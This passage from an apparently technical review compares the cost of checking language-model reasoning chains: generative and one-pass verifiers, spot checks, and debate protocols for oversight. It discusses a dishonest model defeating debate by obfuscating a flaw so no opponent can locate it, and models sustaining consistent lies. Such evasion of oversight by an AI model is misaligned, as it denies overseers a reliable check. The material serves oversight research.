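These comparisons give both verifiers the same number of solutions but not the same amount of compute. If the generator and verifiers are the same size and writing a token takes 8.5 times as long as reading one, ThinkPRM takes about 25 times as long as the one-pass PRM to check a 370-token solution. Generating one solution and critiquing it with ThinkPRM then takes as long as generating and scoring 3.5 solutions with the one-pass PRM, so a fair test would let the one-pass PRM choose from 3.5 times as many solutions.

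That might close the gap in mathematics, but probably not in physics. The one-pass PRM's physics results fell sharply when it chose from 32 solutions, because more solutions also mean more wrong ones that the verifier might score highly.

The one-pass PRM also costs more to train than ThinkPRM but less to use. At 33 cents per human label, the figure calculated earlier, its extra 704,000 labels would cost about $235,000. A critique of 1,037 tokens costs 4.1 cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's output price, so ThinkPRM's critiques would cost as much as those labels after about 5.7 million chains of 9.5 steps. If critiques grow in proportion to the chain, this would happen after about 54,000 chains of 1,000 steps. A verifier of ThinkPRM's size would cost far less per token, so the real numbers of chains are probably much higher, but longer chains would still favour the one-pass PRM.

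ThinkPRM can become more accurate by writing more, up to a point. On 200 olympiad-level problems, Khalifa and colleagues had it recheck its own critique in up to four rounds of thinking, and it finished 15 points ahead of the one-pass PRM. An untrained judge got worse after about 16,000 tokens. Averaging eight independent critiques was hardly better than averaging four, as one would expect if the critiques share many of the same mistakes.

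Within a single critique, once ThinkPRM has called one step incorrect, it becomes more likely to call later steps incorrect too. Khalifa and colleagues call this "step label interference". It does little harm if the aim is to find the first error, but a false alarm at step 20 of a long chain could make the later labels useless.

### Attention over a long critique

A single critique also takes more compute relative to generating the chain when the chain is very long, even if the number of tokens per step stays constant. If the verifier writes c tokens for each token of an L-token chain, it processes (1 + c)L tokens in one sequence, including the chain itself. The linear part of its arithmetic is then 1 + c times the generator's, but the attention part is (1 + c)² times the generator's because it grows with the square of the sequence length.

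With c = 3, the ratio of total arithmetic starts near 4 and approaches 16. For the example model whose linear and quadratic parts are equal at about 49,000 tokens, and a generator of the same size, the figures are:

| Chain length in tokens | One critique for the whole chain | Separate critique per step, prefix cached |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.1 | about 4 |
| 4,000 | 4.9 | about 4 |
| 40,000 | 9.4 | about 4 |

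Separate calls avoid the increase because the critique of one step doesn't attend to the critiques of the others. These figures are calculated, not measured, and they don't include the price of cached tokens. With separate calls, however, the verifier can't reuse a result it worked out while checking an earlier step.

### A new call at every step

Some uses require a verifier call at each step. In beam search, for example, a model writes several possible next steps, a verifier scores them, and the model continues only from the best, so the verifier has to score steps before the chain is finished.

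Khalifa and colleagues used ThinkPRM in this way, with four candidate steps for each partial solution and at most 20 steps in total. But ThinkPRM critiques the whole prefix, so each call covers the earlier steps again. At 109 tokens per step, the critique after step t has 109t tokens, and the critiques along one chain add up to

109 · T(T + 1)/2.

Critiquing every step of a chain of 20 steps, each 40 tokens long, would take about 22,900 tokens, or 29 times the length of the chain. The ratio rises to 138 for 100 steps and 1,364 for 1,000. A single critique at the end would take 2.7 times the chain's length. Additional candidates multiply the generated steps and the critiques equally, so they don't change these ratios.

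Prefix caching saves compute on the tokens that a judge with one-word verdicts rereads, but it can't do the same for these tokens, because they have to be generated. Khalifa and colleagues say that search "can be quite slow", and they used a small 3-billion-parameter generator for it.

A verifier that criticises only the newest step avoids the repetition, and the number of tokens it writes grows linearly with the length of the chain. It can still need many calls, since Ye and colleagues sampled 11 judgements per step, or about 84 for an average solution.

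The way researchers ask a model for verdicts affects accuracy as well as cost. Khalifa and colleagues gave two untrained reasoning models three kinds of instruction. The table gives the models' F1 scores on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench.

| Instruction | QwQ-32B-Preview | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict for the solution | 50.6 and 55.5 | 72.8 and 67.8 |
| Find the first wrong step, then give a verdict | 65.4 and 69.0 | 77.7 and 76.6 |
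| Critique and label every step | 40.1 and 36.6 | 73.3 and 71.4 |

Both models did best when they had to look for the first error. For QwQ, labelling every step was clearly the worst option, so giving more verdicts doesn't always make a check more careful. In each of the six cases, 3% to 19% of the critiques contained no valid verdict.

### More solutions or more checks

A developer with a fixed budget can also skip verification and generate more solutions for a majority vote. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compare the two uses of the budget. If a model writes S solutions and critiques each one V times, and a critique has λ times as many tokens as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

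C = S(1 + λV).

Studies that count only solutions leave out the compute used for critiques, λV, where V is the number of critiques per solution and λ is the compute for one critique relative to one solution. On the MATH problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 critiques per solution matched majority voting while generating a quarter as many solutions. But λ was 2, so each solution with its critiques took 65 times as much compute as a solution alone, and the total was about 16 times that of majority voting.

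Singhi and colleagues tried many combinations of S and V. The table shows how much compute verification needed to match majority voting's best result, and the largest improvement they report.

| Model | Problems | Compute to match majority voting | Improvement, and compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained to verify | MATH | 8 times | 3.8%, at 128 times |
| Llama 8B, trained to verify | AIME 2024 | 16 times | nearly double, at 256 times |
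| Qwen 7B, trained to verify | MATH | 64 times | 5.4%, at 512 times |
| Llama 70B, prompted | MATH | 4 times | 1.7%, at 64 times |
| Llama 70B, prompted | GPQA (science questions) | not given | 2.5%, at 256 times |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5%, at 16 times |

Majority voting is more accurate at low compute budgets because its accuracy rises quickly with extra solutions, but for the 8-billion-parameter model it stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Beyond that, verification is the only one of the two that still raises accuracy. Several of the improvements are small for the size of the tests. The MATH experiments used 128 problems, so a 3.8% improvement is at most about five problems. The AIME 2024 result is more striking and fits another finding that critiques helped most on hard problems. A verifier might identify a correct answer that appears too rarely to win a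 majority vote.

Montgomery and colleagues compared generative verifiers with a baseline that is harder to beat, majority voting plus one-pass scores, which takes almost the same compute as majority voting alone. Their generative verifier was Heimdall, a model trained for verification from the same 32-billion-parameter model that wrote the solutions. Critiquing each of the 32 AIME solutions once took 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, about 1.5 times as many as generating them and 76 times as many as scoring them in one pass.

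With one critique per solution, Heimdall never beat the combination that uses one-pass scores at any number of solutions up to 128. With two critiques per solution, it began to do better at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem, which is enough for 34 solutions with one-pass scores or between 8 and 9 solutions with two critiques each.

The crossover came at 22.5 minutes of processing time per problem on a single H100. The less compute-intensive method led by 15.3 percentage points at 13.8 minutes but by only 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes. Montgomery and colleagues report the 15.3-point lead in their abstract, but the lead may be much smaller at most budgets below the crossover.

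Much of the disagreement between these studies and the work on ThinkPRM disappears once the compute used for critiques is counted. Generative verifiers pick better answers from a given set of solutions, but at low compute budgets, generating more solutions works better. The budget at which verification becomes the better choice depends on the verifier. Singhi and colleagues found that a verifier fine-tuned on critiques by GPT-4o matched an untrained one with up to 16 times less compute. In most of their experiments, good results took at least 32 critiques per solution. Heimdall needed only two, so it spent about three times as much compute on verification as on generation, compared with 64 times for 32 critiques with λ = 2. The tasks and the ways of choosing an answer differ, so this isn't a clean measure of progress, but it suggests that better verifiers can make verification worthwhile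 at much lower budgets, even when each critique is longer than the solution.

The best ratio of checking to generation also changes with the compute budget, C. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of critiques per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best allocation has 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques of each. The ratio of checking to generation therefore rises by a factor of 2.5, even though the chains are no longer.

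### When a candidate is worth checking

A cheap score can also decide which solutions get an expensive check. Dughmi and colleagues derive the best rule for a developer who keeps generating solutions until one passes. Let g be the cost of generating and scoring a solution and w the cost of the expensive check. If h is the probability that a solution with a given score passes, the developer should check it only when h is above a threshold τ, which satisfies

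w · E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ · g.

The expectation is over the scores of new solutions, and the expected total cost is w/τ. Suppose half of all solutions get a high score and pass 40% of the time, while the other half get a low score and pass 5% of the time. If a check costs ten times as much as generating a solution, τ is 1/3. The developer should then check only high-scoring solutions, which costs as much on average as generating 30 solutions. Checking every solution would cost as much as generating about 49.

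Only the ratio of w to g affects the threshold. If longer chains increase both by the same factor, the rule stays the same. But if w (checking) grows quadratically and g (generation) grows linearly, a chain ten times as long raises the ratio from 10 to 100 and the threshold from 33% to 39%. With a continuous range of scores, fewer solutions would be worth checking as chains grow. Dughmi and colleagues treat both w and g as fixed and list this as a limitation.

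The pass probabilities are unknown in practice, so the paper also introduces ADAP, which generates solutions in growing batches and checks the highest-scoring ones first. Its expected cost is provably at most 154 times the optimum, provided that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. In experiments on the 27 HMMT problems with at least one correct solution, ADAP always found a correct solution and cost about three times as much as the cheapest budget chosen with hindsight. At the same cost as ADAP, a rule with fixed numbers of solutions and checks succeeded in 74% of trials.

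The more demanding check in the mathematics experiments was a comparison with the answer key, which the researchers assumed to be equivalent to ten solutions. In programming, it was a set of hidden tests that took an estimated 20 to 30 seconds of CPU time per program. The time such tests take depends on how long the program runs, not on how much reasoning went into writing it, and they don't check whether that reasoning was sound.

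Neither majority voting nor ADAP helps an overseer who has to judge one particular chain. Sampling more chains can show that others reach the same answer, but not whether step 40 of this chain follows from step 39. Majority voting also needs answers that a program can compare, which proofs and long reports don't have.

### The measured ratios

The table gives the ratios for complete solutions. The ratios for ThinkPRM are estimates based on the average lengths in its training data, and the compute figures assume a generator of the same size. The chain lengths for Montgomery and colleagues are estimates from the reported compute, assuming two operations per parameter per token.

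| Study and checker | Chain length | Calls per chain | Verifier tokens written per generated token | Cost relative to generation | Was length varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dughmi and colleagues, PRM on mathematics | not given in the cost estimate | 1 | 0 | 0.07–0.13 (time) | No |
| Dughmi and colleagues, reward model on programs | about 750 tokens | 1 | 0 | 0.20–0.46 (time) | No |
| Montgomery and colleagues, one-pass verifier | about 10,000 tokens, with the thinking removed before checking | 1 | 0 | 0.02 (arithmetic) | No |
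| Montgomery and colleagues, Heimdall | about 10,000 tokens | 1 per critique | about 1.5 | 1.5 per critique (arithmetic) | No |
| Khalifa and colleagues, ThinkPRM | 9.5 steps, about 300–440 tokens | 1 | 2.4–3.4 | about 4 (arithmetic) | Not as an experiment |
| Singhi and colleagues, trained verifiers | at most 1,024 tokens | 1–32 | 2 per critique | 2–64 (tokens) | No |
| Singhi and colleagues, QwQ-32B | at most 32,768 tokens | 1 per critique | 1 per critique | 1 per critique (tokens) | No |

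Each row gives a ratio at only one typical length, which can't establish a growth rate. Heimdall's ratio is lower than ThinkPRM's on chains more than 20 times as long, but the two verifiers also differ in size, training and test problems, so the comparison doesn't show that critiques get shorter relative to the chains as chains grow. The ratios of 1 and 2 from Singhi and colleagues come from the token limits they set, such as 1,024 for a solution and 2,048 for a critique, rather than from measured lengths.

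The ThinkPRM training data contain a hint that critiques grow more slowly than the number of steps they check. Solutions ranged from one step to 53, and critiques from 207 tokens to 3,669. The critique of a one-step solution therefore had at least 207 tokens per step, while the critique of the 53-step solution had at most about 69. Part of the difference may come from text that every critique needs, such as a restatement of the problem, which adds fewer tokens per step when there are more steps. But the researchers also discarded every critique above 4,096 tokens and told the model to stop at the first error, and both choices keep the critiques of long solutions short.

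A token limit can hide this growth. Khalifa and colleagues tested ThinkPRM with a limit of 8,192 tokens, which is enough for about 75 steps at 109 tokens per step. At that rate, the AIME chains in *Step-Tagging*, which averaged 469 steps, would need critiques of about 51,000 tokens. Under the 8,192-token limit, the verifier would have to either average about 17 tokens per step or stop before the end of the chain.

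## Checking only some steps: proofs and experiments

When judging every step of a long chain would take too much work, a checker can judge only some of them. Whether the work then grows more slowly than the chain depends on how the checker chooses the steps and on how many steps have to be wrong before the answer is wrong.

### Random spot checks

If exactly one of T steps is wrong and a checker inspects m steps at random, the chance of finding the error is m/T. Ten checks always find it in a 10-step chain, but only 1% of the time in a 1,000-step chain. To find it half the time, the checker has to inspect half the steps, so the number of checks still grows linearly with T.

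A checker who inspects only line 6 of the algebra solution, and asks only whether it follows from line 5, will pass it even though it carries forward an earlier error.

Spot checks work much better when a fixed share ε of the steps is wrong. The chance that m checks miss every error is then about (1 − ε)^m. If 10% of the steps are wrong, 29 checks find at least one error 95% of the time, whether the chain has 1,000 steps or a million. Spot checks can also estimate a generator's average error rate, and the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the chain's length. But even when that rate is low, most long chains can contain an error.

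### Results that survive a few errors

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study computations that rely on many human judgements. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a share ε of those judgements is wrong. A false output then requires more than a share ε of the judgements to be wrong, so on the order of 1/ε random checks will probably find a wrong judgement.

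In their most efficient protocol for this case, a model predicts all the human judgements and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so it can't change the list later. It then gives a short cryptographic proof that the output follows from the list. A person checks about 1/ε random entries, however long the computation is. The guarantee covers only models with limited computing power. Without that limit, the number of checks also rises with the number of rounds in which later questions depend on earlier answers.

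A deductive chain that is valid only if every step is valid isn't robust, because one wrong verdict changes the result. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method with a single model can work for all computations of this general kind. If the output depends on every answer, the checker has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority. This wouldn't help much with a deductive chain, because if each of T steps gets three votes, a dishonest model has to falsify only two of the 3T votes to pass a wrong step.

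### Two parties and one disputed step

A second model can do the searching. Suppose one model claims a result after a computation of 1,024 steps, and another disputes it. A judge who can't follow the whole computation can have them play a bisection game:

1. The first model states the intermediate result after step 512.
2. If the second model accepts it, the error must be in steps 513 to 1,024. If not, it must be in steps 1 to 512.
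3. They repeat this with the midpoint of the disputed part until one step remains.
4. The judge checks that step.

Suppose step 700 of a 1,024-step computation is wrong. The second model accepts the result after step 512, rejects the one after 768, and continues halving the range: it accepts 640, rejects 704, accepts 672, 688 and 696, rejects 700, and accepts 698 and 699. The two models now agree on the result after step 699 but not after step 700. The search takes log₂(1,024) = 10 rounds, and a computation of about a million steps would take 20, but in both cases the judge rules on only one step.

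OmegaPRM's binary search halves the chain as the bisection game does, but it uses rollouts and a known answer to decide which half to search, instead of leaving that decision to the second model. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Canetti and colleagues studied a similar model with competing parties in 2013, for computations that a client delegates to untrusted servers.

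### Debate about a written argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) use this game to analyse debate, a proposal for overseeing AI systems in which two models argue about an answer and a person judges. They prove that for a computation of T steps that uses S units of memory, each model needs time on the order of T log T, the judge needs on the order of S log T, and the number of human judgements is constant. The judge's time depends on memory because each intermediate result must include everything later steps rely on. In a chain of reasoning, this could be all the earlier text.

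The halving is unnecessary if the whole chain is already written out. In another protocol from the same paper, one model writes out every step, its opponent names a step that it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements is again constant, and the judge's time is on the order of l log T, where l is the length of a question to the person. The judge and the models can also question separate copies of each model that don't see the rest of the debate, which makes it harder to keep up a consistent lie. The theorem extends to solutions that a model proposes itself, provided that a person with enough time could check the whole argument.

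*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to read. For any function that a circuit of s logic gates can compute, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. The first log₂(s) bits identify the disputed gate, and the other three are the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. For 1,024 gates, the total is 13 bits.

No judge can do much better than this in general. A judge who reads b bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most about 2^b different positions. If the function depends on all n bits of its input, b must therefore be at least log₂(n), and choosing at random lowers this bound by only about three bits. The paper's conclusion mentions around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, regardless of the problem's complexity. But the upper bound depends on the size of the circuit, and is 43 queries for a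 circuit with a trillion gates.

### Who does the rest of the work

The judge does little because one model has to write out all T steps in a form that a person could check, and its opponent has to read them and find the error. If the opponent critiques every step in writing, it can generate several times as many tokens as the chain contains. The number of human verdicts doesn't grow with the chain's length, but the models' computation grows at least linearly.

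Brown-Cohen and colleagues focus on human judgements because these are the scarce resource in training. After training, they would run the debate without people and trust the answer unless the opponent finds a flaw.

The judge may also have to read much more than one step. If step 700 can refer to any earlier step, the judge may need to read all 699 of them, or about 28,000 tokens at 40 tokens per step. In that case, the amount the judge reads grows linearly with the length of the chain, unless the models can identify the few steps that matter.

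The result also depends on how well the opponent finds errors. On olympiad proofs, GPT-5 caught 79% of the incorrect steps and rejected 6% of the correct ones. An opponent with those rates would usually flag a single error in a 1,024-step chain, but would also flag about 61 correct steps. A judge who checked every flagged step would check about 62, and that number would grow linearly with T. This is still far fewer than the 809 random checks needed for a 79% chance of finding the error. A judge who checks only one step has to rely on the opponent to choose the right one.

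The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the models can predict human judgements very accurately. Chen, Kalai and Xi also point out that debate requires two equally able models, the right incentives, and at least one truthful model. The last requirement concerns them most.

### Judges who disagree

People don't always give the same verdict on the same step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse random judgements. They measure a computation's sensitivity by a number K. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most η, the probability of the final result changes by at most Kη. The judge then needs on the order of K² human judgements, which reduces the checking only if K grows more slowly than √T.

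One example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. A model leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in that study's methods. If the opponent challenges the estimate, the judge asks a group of people, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

For a chain that is valid only if every step is valid, K is about T. Suppose people always accept a correct step, and their acceptance rate then falls by 0.01 percentage points. The chance that they accept every step of a correct 1,000-step chain falls by 9.5 points, 950 times as much. With K near 1,000, the protocol would need on the order of a million judgements, far more than checking every step would take.

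The number of judgements can be constant and still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol judges the disputed step about 20 million times. The researchers chose these numbers for a proof, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer judgements.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Relying on an opponent to name the wrong step doesn't work if the opponent knows there is an error but can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has appeared in experiments as well as in theory.

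Suppose a dishonest model claims that a large number x is prime when x is the product of two primes. The model splits the possible divisors up to √x into 1,024 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. Its opponent can quickly show that x isn't prime, so one of these claims must be false. But to identify the false claim, the opponent would have to find a divisor, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time if x is large enough. If the opponent guesses in each round of a bisection game, it reaches the false claim in one game out of 1,024 on average, which is no better than a single random spot check.

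The 2023 protocol avoids this problem by requiring a complete argument in steps that a person can check. For this claim, the model would have to write out every trial division. The prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is an attempt to avoid such long arguments:

1. The prover splits its claim into q subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
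4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, and a person judges at the last level.

The prover's reward depends on how wrong the estimates are and on whether it correctly said they were too high or too low. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can tell which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true and still hold that the overall claim is false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks, the estimate is probably off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the estimate is off by about one point, so the prover gains very little.

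Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, some estimator keeps the average reward for wrong answers below a chosen level η while using a limited multiple of the prover's computation. An honest prover can earn a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels and ρ measures how sensitive a claim is to its subclaims. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the claim's answer changes with probability at most ρε. For example, ρ is 4 for the claim that most studies support a drug when two-thirds of them do.

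Deductive chains do badly by this measure. If a chain is valid only when both halves are valid, ρ is 2. A chain of 1,024 steps then has ten levels, and the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/2,048. The estimator has to keep η below that reward, so the bound on its computation, which grows as 1/η², grows roughly as T². With q subclaims per level, 1/η² grows more slowly than T only if ρ is less than √q. But the bound also contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 280 trillion for q = 16. These are upper bounds from a proof, so the actual computation might be much lower, but they don't guarantee any saving on deductive chains of realistic length.

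The protocol rejects correct arguments that can't be split into subclaims in a stable way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error that an earlier definition of stability caused in the main theorem.

All these results are theoretical. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists as an open question whether debates between real language models show the predicted logarithmic growth.

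### Learning to judge steps

An opponent or judge also has to learn to recognise a wrong step. In *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), a verifier sees one chain after another, predicts where the first wrong step is, and is then given the correct answer. The chains may come from a generator that adapts to the verifier's verdicts, as happens when a PRM guides a search.

Balcan and colleagues distinguish accepting a wrong step from rejecting a correct one. They prove matching upper and lower bounds on the total number of mistakes a verifier makes when it may accept only a limited number of wrong steps. In some of their examples, allowing one more wrong acceptance prevents an arbitrarily large number of wrong rejections. They also prove that a learned verifier can turn a weak generator into a strong one by rejecting bad candidates and having the generator try again, if the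 weak generator has at least a small chance of writing a correct next step.

These results concern how well a verifier can learn. The verifier still gives a verdict on every prefix, so a chain of T steps needs T verdicts. Balcan and colleagues also assume that a step's correctness depends only on the problem and the earlier steps. This assumption fits most reasoning, but those earlier steps can be long.

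### Checking every few steps

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, tested a search in which a PRM checks only every g-th step. With g = 1 their method is ordinary beam search, and when g is the length of the solution it chooses the best of several complete solutions. They had noticed that a PRM's scores often hardly change from one step to the next. More than half of the differences across two steps were below 1% of the score range.

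The best interval g depended on the generator. On MATH problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with g = 3, where its peak accuracy was about four percentage points higher than with g = 1. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with g = 2, and a Llama model without special training in mathematics did best with g = 1. Harder MATH problems usually needed more frequent checks. On AIME problems, however, less frequent checks often did better, perhaps because they let the search explore more widely.

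When Chen and colleagues chose the interval between checks using separate practice problems, their search used 41% to 54% less computation than beam search and was 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more accurate. But most of the saving came from generating less text, because the method also extends fewer candidates. Their formula for computation treats each PRM call as reading a single token, so it doesn't measure how much less the PRM reads when the interval is longer.

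Checking only some steps may save very little on a single chain. The PRM has to read the skipped steps anyway to judge the next one, so with caching it still reads L new tokens in total. Without caching, checking every third step of a 1,000-step chain cuts the reading from 20 million tokens to about 6.7 million, but the total still grows quadratically with T.

Longer intervals can also waste generation. Suppose each step is correct 99% of the time, a perfect checker inspects each stretch of g steps, and the generator rewrites the whole stretch if anything in it is wrong. A stretch then takes 0.99^(−g) attempts on average. For a chain of 1,000 steps:

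| Steps per check (g) | Verifier calls | Steps written and read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 111 | 1,106 |
| 100 | 27 | 2,732 |
| 500 | 304 | 152,000 |

The number of calls is lowest when the interval g is about 1 divided by the error rate. Even at this interval, the number of calls grows linearly with the chain length T if the error rate is fixed. If chains become ten times as long and the error rate falls to a tenth, the best interval also becomes ten times as long. The number of calls then stays at about 27, but the number of steps to read rises tenfold.

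Chen and colleagues tried intervals of up to four steps in searches of about 12 steps, so the experiments can't show whether the best interval lengthens in this way.

### Choosing which candidates to check

In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, Qu (2026) saves verifier calls by checking fewer candidates for each step. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model proposes several next steps in a fixed format. A program discards those that break explicit rules, for example by using an undefined symbol, and a learned score ranks the others. The method then sends the best candidates to a PRM. How many it sends depends on the spread of the scores, which Qu uses as a measure of uncertainty.

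The table gives the results on 500 MATH problems, with the parts of the method added one at a time.

| Method | Verifier calls per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 solutions | 64 | 42.4% |
| Beam search | 64 | 51.8% |
| Check every candidate | 64 | 45.0% |
| Discard candidates that break a rule | 58 | 47.6% |
| Also rank the candidates | 54 | 51.8% |
| Also vary the number of checks | 44.8 | 55.2% |

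The full method used 30% fewer calls than beam search and was 3.4 percentage points more accurate. The 44% saving reported in the abstract doesn't match these figures. The call count excludes the computation for ranking the candidates and for training the ranking model. That training required PRM verdicts on every candidate that passed the rules. This extra work might cancel much of the saving with a PRM that needs only one pass, but the saving would matter more with a human expert or a judge that needs much more computation.

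The method can reduce the number of candidates the PRM checks and rejects, but each accepted step still needs one successful check, so the number of calls must grow at least linearly with chain length. Qu didn't vary chain length.

### Slower growth or a smaller constant

The table shows how many verdicts a judge has to give on one finished chain. The number of random checks is set for a 95% chance of finding an error, and the last row uses GPT-5's error rates on olympiad proofs.

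| Method | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | linear |
| Every third step | 4 | 34 | 334 | linear |
| Random checks, one step wrong | 10 | 95 | 950 | linear |
| Random checks, 10% of steps wrong | 10 | 25 | 29 | levels off |
| Opponent names the wrong step | 1 | 1 | 1 | constant |
| Opponent flags steps, judge checks every flag | 1 | 7 | 61 | linear |

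Saving a constant fraction of the calls helps only up to a certain length. With a fixed number of calls, checking every third step covers a chain three times as long, and a 30% saving covers one 1.4 times as long. Even if the two savings multiplied, they would not cover a chain ten times as long. An opponent that can name the wrong step keeps the judge's workload constant at any length, but only if its false alarms don't increase with the number of steps it reads.

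## Very long traces and deployed systems

Most chains in the cost studies have fewer than 20 steps and a few hundred tokens. Reasoning models write far more than that before they answer. The full text of this thinking is often called a trace, and hardly anybody has measured the cost of checking traces as long as today's.

### How long the traces are

DeltaBench, the data set from *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,236 traces in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, with an average of 4,418 tokens each. The traces come from models of late 2024 and early 2025, including QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. The AIME traces in *Step-Tagging* are longer, at about 13,100 tokens each (469 steps of 28 tokens). *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's model often couldn't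 finish a rigorous proof of a hard olympiad problem in one attempt of 128,000 tokens.

The ratios in the last column of the table are calculated, not measured. They come from the formula for rollouts from every step, with eight rollouts and steps of 40 tokens.

| Traces | Tokens | Units in the study | Rollout tokens per token of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd and PRM800K, average | about 260 | 6–7 steps | 22 |
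| DeltaBench, average | 4,418 | 16 sections | 440 |
| *Step-Tagging*, AIME average | about 13,100 | 469 steps | 1,310 |
| DeltaBench, longest | 13,246 | at most 53 sections | 1,320 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, limit for one attempt | 128,000 | not divided | 12,800 |

Rollouts for a 128,000-token trace would total 1.6 billion tokens and cost about $65,500 at GPT-6.2 Astra's output price. This estimate assumes eight rollouts per step, but more would be needed if rollouts from early steps rarely succeed.

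People would also struggle to check very long traces. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a person would need 14 minutes just to read the average DeltaBench trace and nearly seven hours to read one of 128,000 tokens.

### Labelling sections instead of steps

He et al. first split each trace at its blank lines. This produced so many steps, many of them trivial, that labelling them all would have been very hard. They therefore had GPT-4 group the steps into sections, each covering one sub-task. The average trace has 16 sections of about 276 tokens.

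Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates then answered four questions about each section: whether it tries a new strategy, whether it helps to reach the answer, whether it contains an error, and whether it reflects on earlier work. If they found an error, they also marked the first wrong step in the section, explained the mistake and corrected it. Judging sections instead of 40-token steps reduces the number of verdicts by a factor of about seven, but the annotators still have to read every line. He and colleagues say the high cost of annotation makes the data set hard to enlarge. They had used automatic checks to pick out traces that probably contained errors, so their annotators spent less time on sound traces than an overseer would.

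The number of sections appears to grow more slowly than the number of tokens, so a section count probably understates how much more there is to read in a long trace. The shortest trace has 180 tokens and at least two sections, which average at most 90 tokens each. The longest has at most 53 sections, which average at least 250 tokens each. These two traces are only weak evidence of a trend.

### When a trace corrects itself

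Reasoning models often go back over their work. Suppose the algebra solution continued after the slip in line 5:

5. So 5x = 6x − 7.
6. So x = 7.
7. Check: 7/(21 − 7) = 7/14 = 1/2, which isn't 2/5.
8. Wait, 2 × 7 is 14, so 5x = 6x − 14.
9. So x = 14.

A labeller who stops at the first error marks line 5 and never reaches the correction. If a program then marks everything after line 5 as wrong, lines 8 and 9 are mislabelled. Because the final answer is correct, an ORM should pass the whole trace, even though line 5 is false.

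"First error" could mean the first false statement, which is line 5 here, or the first false statement that the model never retracts, which this trace doesn't have. The second meaning is more useful for deciding whether to trust the answer, but a checker has to read to the end to apply it.

A checker also can't assume that "wait" introduces a successful correction, since about 68% of reflections in DeltaBench didn't lead to the right answer. DeltaBench's annotators judged 27% of the reasoning to be redundant, but a checker has to identify those parts before it can skip them.

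### Accuracy as chains get longer

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of how self-correction and length affect different verifiers. The researchers trained four verifiers from the same base models: a scoring ORM, a scoring PRM, and a generative version of each. The generative ORM writes a critique of the whole solution and then one verdict, while the generative PRM writes a verdict for each step. The test used multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law, health and engineering. Llama-3.1-8B wrote up to 128 solutions to each question. The researchers split these solutions into steps at blank lines, and a larger Llama model labelled the steps.

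In mathematics, with human labels from PRM800K, the scoring PRM beat the scoring ORM, as earlier work had found. Across the 14 fields, the two scoring models were about equal, the generative PRM did badly, and the generative ORM did best. When the researchers sorted the solutions into eight groups by number of steps, both PRMs did worse relative to the ORMs as the step count rose.

They also compared each verifier's improvement over majority voting in each field with the average number of steps in that field. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the scoring PRM, 0.32 for the scoring ORM and 0.40 for the generative ORM. With only 14 fields, a correlation weaker than about 0.53 could easily arise by chance, so only the generative PRM's result is convincing.

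Lee and colleagues explain the decline with a theorem. Let f be the true score of a solution and f̂ the PRM's score. Under their assumptions, the average of (log f̂ − log f)² is at least

(σ² − 2γ)T,

where σ² is the least variance of the error at any step and γ limits how far the errors of different steps cancel. If σ² − 2γ is 0.01, the score of a 10-step chain is typically off by a factor of at least 1.4. The factor is 2.7 for 100 steps and 24 for 1,000.

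Their bound for ORMs doesn't grow with T, but the proof assumes that an ORM's noise stays below a fixed level at any length, which is the point in doubt. The theorem for PRMs adds up the errors of all the steps, as happens when step scores are multiplied, but the experiments used the lowest step score. The theorem therefore shows why PRMs could get worse with length, but not that ORMs avoid the same problem.

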